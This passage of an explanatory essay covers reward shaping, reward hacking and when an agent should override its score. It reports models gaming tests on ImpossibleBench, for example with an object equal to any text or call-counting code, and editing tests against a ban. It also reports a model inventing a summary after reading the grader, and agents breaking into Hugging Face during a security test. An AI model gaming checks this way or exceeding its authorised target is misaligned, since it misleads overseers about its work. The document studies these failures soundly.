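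Setting γ = 1 turns F into φ(s′) − φ(s), which is the cube study's reward. The match is exact only if the learner doesn't discount either. If it does, the bonuses add up to

−φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

which amounts to a small payment for the level of the score at every step, and so a reason to linger in high-scoring states. Time limits matter too. With the sticker score, a run that stops at 42 keeps 28 more points than one that stops at 14, although neither has solved the cube.

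### The best policy and the way there

The theorem compares finished policies. It gives no guarantee about how long a learner will take to find the best one, or whether it will find it at all. In the letter puzzle, suppose that each swap costs one point, γ is 1, and the learner is at CBAD. These are the rewards for its first swap under two different scores:

| First swap leads to | Swaps then needed | Reward if φ counts correct letters | Reward if φ is minus the true distance |
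|---|---|---|---|
| BCAD | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| CABD | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| CBDA | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Both scores lead to the same optimal policy. With the true distance, a learner can pick a good swap from the immediate reward. The count of correct letters doesn't help it do that here, so the learner has to find out from later rewards which swaps were worth making.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* made this precise for learners that store Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action. A learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that doesn't but has φ added to its initial estimates. The score therefore works as a first guess. A good guess leaves less to learn, but the learner has to correct a bad one through experience, which may take longer than the training lasts.

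The closest test to the cube puzzle comes from automated planning. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, trained neural networks on nine types of problem from a 2023 planning competition. They kept the network and the training method the same and changed only the reward. Their progress score was the number of goal conditions that a state already met. These are the results for five of the nine rewards, averaged over three runs:

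| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Final score, paid at the end | 40.4% |
| Final score, plus the change in a planning heuristic | 41.6% |
| Change in the score after every move | 39.5% |
| Any rise above the best score so far | 32.6% |
| Change in the score, relative to its current level | 28.1% |

Without discounting, the changes in the score add up to the final score minus a constant, so the first and third rewards rank complete attempts identically. The third gives feedback much earlier, but that didn't help. The planning heuristic, added in the theorem's form, was ahead by only 1.2 points. It did better on Blocks (70.2 per cent against 62.9) and worse on Ferry (5.5 against 7.4), and it often led to much longer plans.

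Rewarding an agent only for new records of progress cut the success rate on Transport from 71.4 per cent to 30.7 per cent. This scheme prevents the agent from earning reward twice for the same progress, as in the bicycle problem, but it also lets an agent that has set a record lose all its progress without penalty.

Shuhailo and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other planning problems or learning methods. Their "sparse" reward gave partial credit for each goal condition met at the end, even if the plan as a whole had failed. The denser rewards might have helped more when compared with a reward for complete success alone.

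### When partial credit helps

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in such a case. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 51 pairs on one and 67 on the other. The lines share one pair, so the answer is 117.

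The sparse reward paid only for the right answer. For the dense one, a second language model checked the solution for five key steps and gave partial credit, with much more for the later steps. Clay and colleagues also prepared two altered versions of the model, one trained towards the answer beforehand and one trained away from it. These are the shares of 128 attempts that were correct:

| Starting model | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
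|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model rarely found the answer, so the sparse reward gave it little to learn from. The dense reward gave partial credit, which let it learn one step at a time, and some of its final solutions took different routes from the reference solution. The model that already succeeded a quarter of the time had little need for partial credit. The model that had never succeeded still never did, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, so anyone tracking only that reward would have thought training was going well.

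This is good evidence that progress rewards can teach a model something it could hardly do before. But the training and the test used the same problem, and Clay and colleagues already had the solution when they wrote the five steps. In a simpler test, the model had to produce an exact film quotation, and the dense reward increased as its text needed fewer edits to match the target. This raised a small model's success rate to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the sparse reward. For a model that already knew the quotation well, the dense reward did worse than the sparse one, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact words.

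### What the extra feedback costs

Writing out the key steps for thousands of problems by hand is impractical, so researchers look for automatic substitutes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested one that estimates progress by sampling. They cut each solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success from that point, and the reward for each segment of the solution is the change in that estimate from the segment's start to its end. This is the same difference reward used in the cube study, with the chance of success as the score.

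They added it to GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO rewards only the final answer. Whether the progress reward helped Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics depended on what they held equal:

| Compared at equal | Accuracy relative to standard GRPO |
|---|---|
| Training updates | +1.5 points |
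| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated text | −14.3 points |

The extra endings made up 91 per cent of all the text the model generated. For the same amount of text, training with standard GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the progress reward made 50. With only one ending from each cut, the progress reward still trailed standard GRPO by 6.8 points when both used the same amount of text and by 2.2 points when both ran for the same time.

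Even this accurate measure of progress did harm when Singh and colleagues gave it a large weight in separate runs. Accuracy ended 12.4 points below standard GRPO after the same number of updates. The reward's updates still closely matched an independent estimate of the best direction, so the reward had not started to point the wrong way. But the model's choices had become more random and had drifted far from where they started, which suggests it was over-optimising the reward.

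These results don't contradict Clay and colleagues'. The model in the sampling study already solved a fair number of its problems, so final answers gave it plenty to learn from, and it had more to gain from extra practice than from finer feedback. On a problem it almost never solves, a thousand more updates from failed attempts might teach it nothing. But sampled endings wouldn't help much either, because nearly all of them would fail.

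### A small bonus that took over

Wang (2026) describes a more dramatic failure in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where success earned 10 points and failure none. Before each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a tenth of the change in its accuracy. These bonuses add up to a tenth of the difference between the agent's final and initial accuracy, so it could gain or lose at most 0.1 points over a whole attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

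In every ALFWorld run that kept this bonus under standard GRPO, prediction accuracy rose towards 100 per cent and task success fell to about zero. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise don't simply shut themselves in a dark room where nothing happens, which is very similar to what Wang's agents did.

The cause was GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts all fail and collect bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The standard deviation is about 0.022, so the normalised rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making every bonus ten times smaller shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor and leaves the normalised rewards unchanged, so when every attempt fails, the bonus determines the whole update, however small it is.

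Wang's version normalised individual steps instead of whole attempts, which allowed even larger values. As expected under this explanation, bonuses of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 times the change in accuracy all led to collapse, with final success rates of 0 or 1 per cent. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did about as well as those with no bonus, but no better.

The 1999 theorem didn't cover these agents, partly because their score depended on their own predictions and not just on the state of the world. A score that does meet the theorem's conditions can still be useless to a learner that compares only total rewards. If all the attempts in a group start from the same state and φ is zero at the end, their bonuses add up to the same total, so subtracting the average removes them. To benefit from the bonus, the learner has to credit individual steps, and the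 normalisation can then inflate small differences again.

### Partial credit for the wrong click

The web agents in *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) were misled in a simpler way. They learned to carry out office tasks on web pages by predicting the next action in a recorded solution. The reward that worked best gave 1 for the exact action, 0.1 for the right type of action on the wrong element, and 0.1 for correct formatting.

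Zhuang and colleagues also gave partial credit for how closely the agent's text resembled the right action. Average reward quickly reached about 0.6, then fluctuated while the agent's answers shrank to almost no text. The agent had learned to repeat the most common click in its prompts, "click('a324')", whatever the task. If the right action is "click('a517')", ten of the 13 characters match even though the agent has clicked the wrong button. In a mixed version, which gave partial credit only for the details of an action, the agent learned to keep acting long after it should have stopped.

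Zhuang and colleagues call this reward hacking. The resemblance score is highest for the exact action, so a perfect learner would still have found it. But the agent could get most of the credit with a stock answer, without reading the page, and reading it correctly added comparatively little. The cube study's face score avoids this particular problem because it gives no credit for a nearly finished face.

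### Why some models tolerate bad rewards

Sometimes a bad reward does surprisingly little harm. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained two models with correct rewards, random rewards and rewards that were simply wrong. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Model and test | Before | Correct | Random | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
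| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation (newly defined symbols) | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |

Wu and colleagues argue that a model needs accurate rewards to learn something new, but that almost any training can bring out an ability it already has. They measure how well a model already fits a task by how often at least one of several attempts is right. A rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the mathematics tests before. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21 per cent of the time. But neither model could do this for any Operation question, and bad rewards still raised both models' scores on those questions.

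Random rewards can harm a model even when it seems to fit the task well. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and its accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 86 per cent to about 32. They suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of problems strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good.

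Tests of progress rewards on familiar problems can therefore be misleading. If accuracy rises, the model may have improved because of the reward or despite it. A comparison run with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

### Paying for effort only after success

One remedy is to withhold the bonus unless the agent also does well on the task. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, used this to train a web-search agent that had to keep rewording its queries. Paying for every search would encourage pointless ones, so they tied the payment to the quality of the answer:

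bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward

The answer reward rises from 0 to 0.9 in four equal steps. A wrong answer earns no bonus, while a partly or fully right one earns up to 15 per cent extra, with the maximum reached at 30 calls. The bonus can never make up for a worse answer. For example, a half-right answer with 30 calls earns about 0.52, while a three-quarters-right answer with no calls earns 0.675.

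The trained agent answered 59.8 per cent of the questions on one test correctly, up from 51.1 before training, with smaller gains on two others. It is unclear how much the bonus contributed, because Nong and colleagues tested the agent with less memory and without their method of trimming old search results, but never without the bonus. The agent also averaged about 55 tool calls per question, well beyond the 30 at which the bonus stops growing, so something else must have caused much of the searching.

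The gate also removes the bonus when guidance would be most useful. If every attempt fails, every bonus is zero, as with a sparse reward. If every attempt succeeds, the bonus could instead have too much influence. When all 16 answers are fully right and none incurs a penalty, their rewards differ only because of the number of calls. Nong and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, and Wang's calculation suggests that training would then favor longer searches quite strongly, even on questions that need only one call. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

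### Changing the reward as the agent learns

A reward that helps a beginner may be useless later, so another remedy is to keep adjusting it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) develops a method in which a teacher chooses the rewards that should most help the learner given its current policy. In the letter puzzle, the teacher might begin by rewarding the final swap, then reward earlier swaps as the learner improves. Learners that start with different policies may also need different rewards.

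The teacher must already know the optimal policy, so the method doesn't work on unsolved problems. Devidze also proposes a version where the agent designs its own rewards from its experience and adds a bonus for exploring. The test environments were small, such as a grid of rooms and a line where the agent must collect a key before going to the goal.

A simpler adjustment is to fade the bonus out. This failed in Wang's experiments because the normalisation cancelled each reduction, so a shrinking bonus had the same effect as a constant one. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the bonus while the agents were still improving. A designer would need to know in advance when to do that, or watch task success closely enough to notice when it starts to fall.

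Singh and colleagues had more success when they left the reward unchanged and trained the model on problems it seemed likely to solve about half the time. They chose these because standard GRPO gets no training signal from a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong. With the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points for a smaller model. Even this gain was modest, since doubling the initial learning rate achieved nearly as much.

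### Searching for a reward

Designers can also let a program look for the reward, as Sorg did with the simulated bird. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried this on small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. The reward was the fall in

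V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where h is the level of each need and w its weight. The search also chose how much each event relieved its need and how fast the need returned, which made 12 numbers in all.

Metoyer compared 240 candidate rewards on two tasks and then tested the chosen one on a third. Agents with this reward had a success rate of 46 per cent on the third task, averaged over the whole of training, compared with 0.4 per cent for agents that had only the task's own reward. This is a strong result for a reward that used no knowledge of the new task. A hand-made reward that singled out the right key and door reached 77 per cent, so task knowledge still helped a great deal.

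Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that set every need to zero at no cost. Average success over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below the 29 per cent that agents without any added reward had managed on the same task.

The needs can't fall below zero, so the agents could not press the button for unlimited reward. They collected an average of 0.637 per episode from their needs, just under the maximum of 0.640, compared with 0.592 without the button. Late in training they pressed it on only 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. A likely explanation is that the button broke the link between the reward and the task. Without it, the agents had to handle keys and doors to relieve their needs, and so learned to solve the puzzle, but with it they could get nearly all of the reward without going near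 a door.

In an earlier study with a hand-designed reward, Metoyer found that agents learned to press a similar button and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was still the optimal policy under that reward. The search could not have guarded against the button, because no candidate had been tested with one. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search environments, but this helps only with exploits the designer anticipates.

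## When should an agent set aside the score it was given?

Designers can't foresee every fault in a score, so a capable agent will sometimes have to choose between the score and the purpose behind it. Ignoring a bad score can be the right choice, but an agent can also abandon the purpose and keep the score, or abandon both.

### Dropping the score or dropping the goal

Suppose the designer of the letter puzzle asks for alphabetical order but gives points for displaced letters, and the agent starts at CBAD. The agent might notice that the score leads away from the solution, ignore it and pursue the designer's goal by searching for ABCD. If it instead stops at BCDA, where the score is highest, it has abandoned that goal for the score, which is reward hacking. Or it might decide that reverse order is better and stop at DCBA, replacing the designer's goal with its own.

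The final row doesn't always show which of these has happened. DCBA also earns the highest score, so an agent that stops there may have been pursuing either the points or reverse order. The designer could find out by changing the score, since a reward hacker would follow the new score and an agent with its own goal would not.

GPT-5 kept the same goal when it stopped following the staged progress score and built the white cross instead. Its first program for climbing the score and the program that built the cross both contained the same test for a solved cube. The score was never the objective, since Gao and colleagues define success by a separate sparse reward and describe the score as an optional guide.

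GPT-5 could ignore the score safely because a solved cube is easy to recognise. If it had been wrong to distrust the score, it would have wasted some steps but could not have mistaken an unsolved cube for a solved one. An agent writing a fair summary or a reliable program has no such test. If it ignores the score, it has to rely on its own idea of what the designer wanted.

### The score as evidence

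Sorg's work on rewards for limited agents assumed that the designer knew her goal and chose a reward to suit the agent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a limited designer, who writes a reward that works in the situations she has in mind but overlooks the rest. The agent should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what she wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind.

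In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She thinks only of maps with grass and dirt, so her reward doesn't cover lava. A reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot can't conclude from Alice's reward that lava is safe.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. People who hear "some of the apples are red" usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise asks what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. The formula for this assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training world:

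P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · f(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M)

- w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, as a list of weights, such as −3 for each square of grass.
- w\* is the reward she really wants, in the same form.
- M is the training world she had in mind.
- ξ is a path through that world, f(ξ) counts the squares of each kind on it, and w\* · f(ξ) is what the path is really worth to her.
- π(ξ | w̃, M) is the probability that the robot takes path ξ when it is given w̃, and E averages over those paths.
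- β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At 0 she picks one at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best.

To turn these values into probabilities, the robot divides each by the sum over all the rewards that Alice could have written. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying by its prior belief in each possible true reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) · P(w\*)

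Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. There are only three possible rewards, all equally likely beforehand, and Alice writes the first. For simplicity, β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route under the reward it has:

| Possible true reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Chance that Alice writes the first reward | Robot's belief afterwards |
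|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Lava is deadly | −1 | −3 | −100 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Grass is fine | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.11 | 10% |

The first two rewards send the robot over the dirt, and the third sends it over the grass. If the first reward is the true one, the dirt route is worth −4 and the grass route −6, so the chance that Alice writes it is

e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−4 + e^−6) = 0.47

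The calculation is the same if lava is deadly, because the training map has no lava. If grass is fine, the grass route is worth −2, and the chance is

e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−4 + e^−2) = 0.11

The dirt route scores −4 under all three rewards. The third becomes less likely only because a designer who didn't mind grass could have written a better reward. Raising β to 3 would almost rule out the third reward, but no value of β distinguishes between the first two.

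On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or go around them on six squares of dirt. Alice's reward gives −2 for the lava route and −6 for the dirt route, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava. A robot that allows for all three rewards finds that the lava route is worth −91 on average and −200 at worst, so it goes around.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. They counted how many runs touched lava for a robot that took the written reward literally and for robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them.

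When the robots had a separate label for each kind of ground, the cautious ones reliably avoided the lava. Another version tested for reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot sometimes went to these false targets, while a cautious one preferred a target that showed up on both sensors.

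In the harder versions, the robots saw 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a label. The cautious robots still mostly avoided lava when the reward was fitted directly to the measurements. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The experimenters wrote the rewards themselves, and in the simpler versions they chose them at random. The experiment therefore shows that the method can protect a robot from an omission, but not that real designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes. The formula treats errors as independent, whereas a real designer might overlook the same kind of danger every time.

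### When the robot infers the wrong goal

The robot can only consider rewards that are on its list. If "Lava is deadly" were missing from the table, lava would be no worse than dirt under both remaining rewards, and the robot would drive through it without caution. More training on maps without lava would not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no simple weighting of the three colours could express what the designer wants.

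A longer list helps, but it can make the robot too cautious. Suppose an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be worth +50 or −10. Its average value is +20, but a robot that plans for the worst will avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. In one version of the planner, the robot tries to stay where it is when it is very unsure. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

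Computation is another obstacle. To judge one possible true reward, the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward that Alice might have written. That is easy with three rewards and two routes, but a thousand rewards would mean solving a thousand planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One considered only a sample of the rewards, and the other inferred Alice's wishes by treating the best behaviour on the training map as if she had demonstrated it β times. Both still require the robot to plan, which GPT-5 found difficult on the cube.

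A language model can guess what people probably mean without doing any of these calculations, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing. This takes much less computation and may cover goals that nobody thought to list. But the guess can be wrong, and the designer has no explicit list of alternatives to inspect.

### Tests that contradict the goal

The clearest recent evidence of how language models treat a faulty measure comes from programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing tasks and alters their unit tests, which are short checks that code gives the expected results. *One-off* tasks change a single expected answer, in one case from the correct 2 to 3. *Conflicting* tasks keep the correct test and add another that requires a different result for the same input.

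The instructions told the models to put the written description first and to stop if a test contradicted it. An honest solution always fails, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. They used 103 difficult LiveCodeBench problems, which mostly involve writing a single function, and 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real software. Each task had a one-off version and a conflicting version.

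GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. The average across all the models tested was 38 per cent. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated.

When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that would equal any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how many times the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

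The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest version told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible. That contradiction doesn't explain most of the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the instructions didn't mention passing the tests. The strictest version told models to stop and explain any faulty test. It cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent under the loosest version to 1 per cent, but o3's fell only to 33. Strict wording helped much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50.

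Models cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered success on the ordinary tasks, which means the tests also helped models do legitimate work.

Counting every pass as cheating doesn't distinguish models that give up the designer's goal from models that correct a faulty test without permission. In one published case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test that stated the reverse of the correct condition, edited it to state the opposite, and explained why. The edit seems to have corrected the test, so the model may have kept the designer's goal while breaking an explicit ban on editing tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79 per cent of the Claude models' cheating involved edited tests, and the cheating rate can't show how many of those edits were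 attempts at correction.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend on 30 large programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as

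gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. The gaps also tended to grow with project size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. In the most blatant case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

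But a gap can also come from weak programming rather than reward hacking. A model can build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together, which probably explains part of the larger gaps for weaker models. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because an honest but incompetent model fails its tests.

Models also exploit scores in tasks other than programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested mostly 2025 models in eight settings, including sales and customer service. They counted an action as *specification gaming* if it scored well but was not what the developers or users intended. In the sales setting, a model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

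In one run, Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article but found that it was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. Training may encourage this behaviour. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its instructions 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version it came from.

Later models vary widely in how often they cheat, even within one family. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found in November that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 per cent for Haiku 5.5.

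In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released that September, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

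How models behave on impossible tasks may also be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary work. *ALEval*, a study of whether models lie about reward hacking, raises this concern about its own results, which rely on ImpossibleBench. However, models have also hacked rewards on tests that weren't designed to provoke it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that searched the internet for the answers to test questions, and others that found information about later versions of the software in its change history.

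### Follow the score or interpret it?

If an agent always follows its stated score, anyone who knows the score can tell what the agent is trying to do, and the designer can trace a bad result to the score and correct it. When an agent acts on its own reading of the designer's wishes, it is harder to tell whether a surprising action was a mistake, a sensible correction or the pursuit of a different goal. The agent may also overrule a correct score because it wrongly believes the score is faulty.

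An agent can also use its interpretation of a task as an excuse to pursue the score. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database software from relying on outdated setting names, but the test had been altered to require the program to prefer an outdated name when both old and new were present. Opus argued that the software should stay compatible with older versions, and wrote code that passed. The code contradicted the task, but another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus had invented the justification or misunderstood the task.

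The case for letting an agent interpret its score is that measures are often faulty and designers can't plan for every situation. An agent that follows its score literally is also less predictable than it seems in situations the designer didn't foresee. Alice knows exactly what her robot will maximise, but she won't expect it to drive into lava if she has never thought about lava. Literal agents can also weaken accountability, because if an agent changes its code to pass an incorrect test, the designer sees a pass and has no reason to look for a fault.

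The two sides disagree when nobody has said whether the score or the description takes priority and the agent can't check the goal for itself. The right choice then depends on how likely the agent is to be right about the score and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The two sides needn't disagree about the cube, where the score was only a guide and the agent could check the goal, or about ImpossibleBench, whose instructions say that the description takes priority.

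Suppose that following a faulty score costs 10, overruling a sound one costs 30, and stopping to ask costs 2. If p is the probability that the score is faulty, the expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 10p | p is below 0.20 |
| Ask the designer | 2 | p is between 0.20 and 0.93 |
| Overrule the score | 30(1 − p) | p is above 0.93 |

Someone who favours literal obedience might assign a much larger loss to wrongly overruling a score, because doing so even once could make people trust the agent less in every later task. An advocate of interpretation might point out that a faulty score can cause a loss far greater than 10, as it does in Lavaland.

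The calculation also depends on the agent estimating p accurately. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that its scores are faulty, but in cases like these it is right only 60 per cent of the time. It will overrule the scores and lose 12 on average, when it would have lost 6 by following them and 2 by asking. An overconfident agent may therefore do better under a rule that forbids it to overrule a score, even though the rule would hinder an agent with better judgment.

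An agent that asks a person what to do avoids much of the dispute, because it neither games the measure nor replaces it. Zhong and colleagues tested a similar option by letting models end a task and flag it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by a fairly small amount. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting models opt out, or explicitly forbidding the exploit, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

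An agent that asked about every small doubt would be of little use. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. This is close to the rule in the table, although the announcement doesn't report how often the model correctly identifies consequential decisions.

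Designers can also look for contradictions before an agent starts. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates a programming task's description and tests into formal statements. If no program could satisfy both, the proof checker Lean produces a certificate of the conflict. This can catch a test that contradicts the description, but not a danger that both leave out, such as Alice's lava. Asking Alice wouldn't catch it either if the robot's list of possible rewards didn't include "Lava is deadly," because the robot would see no reason to ask about it.
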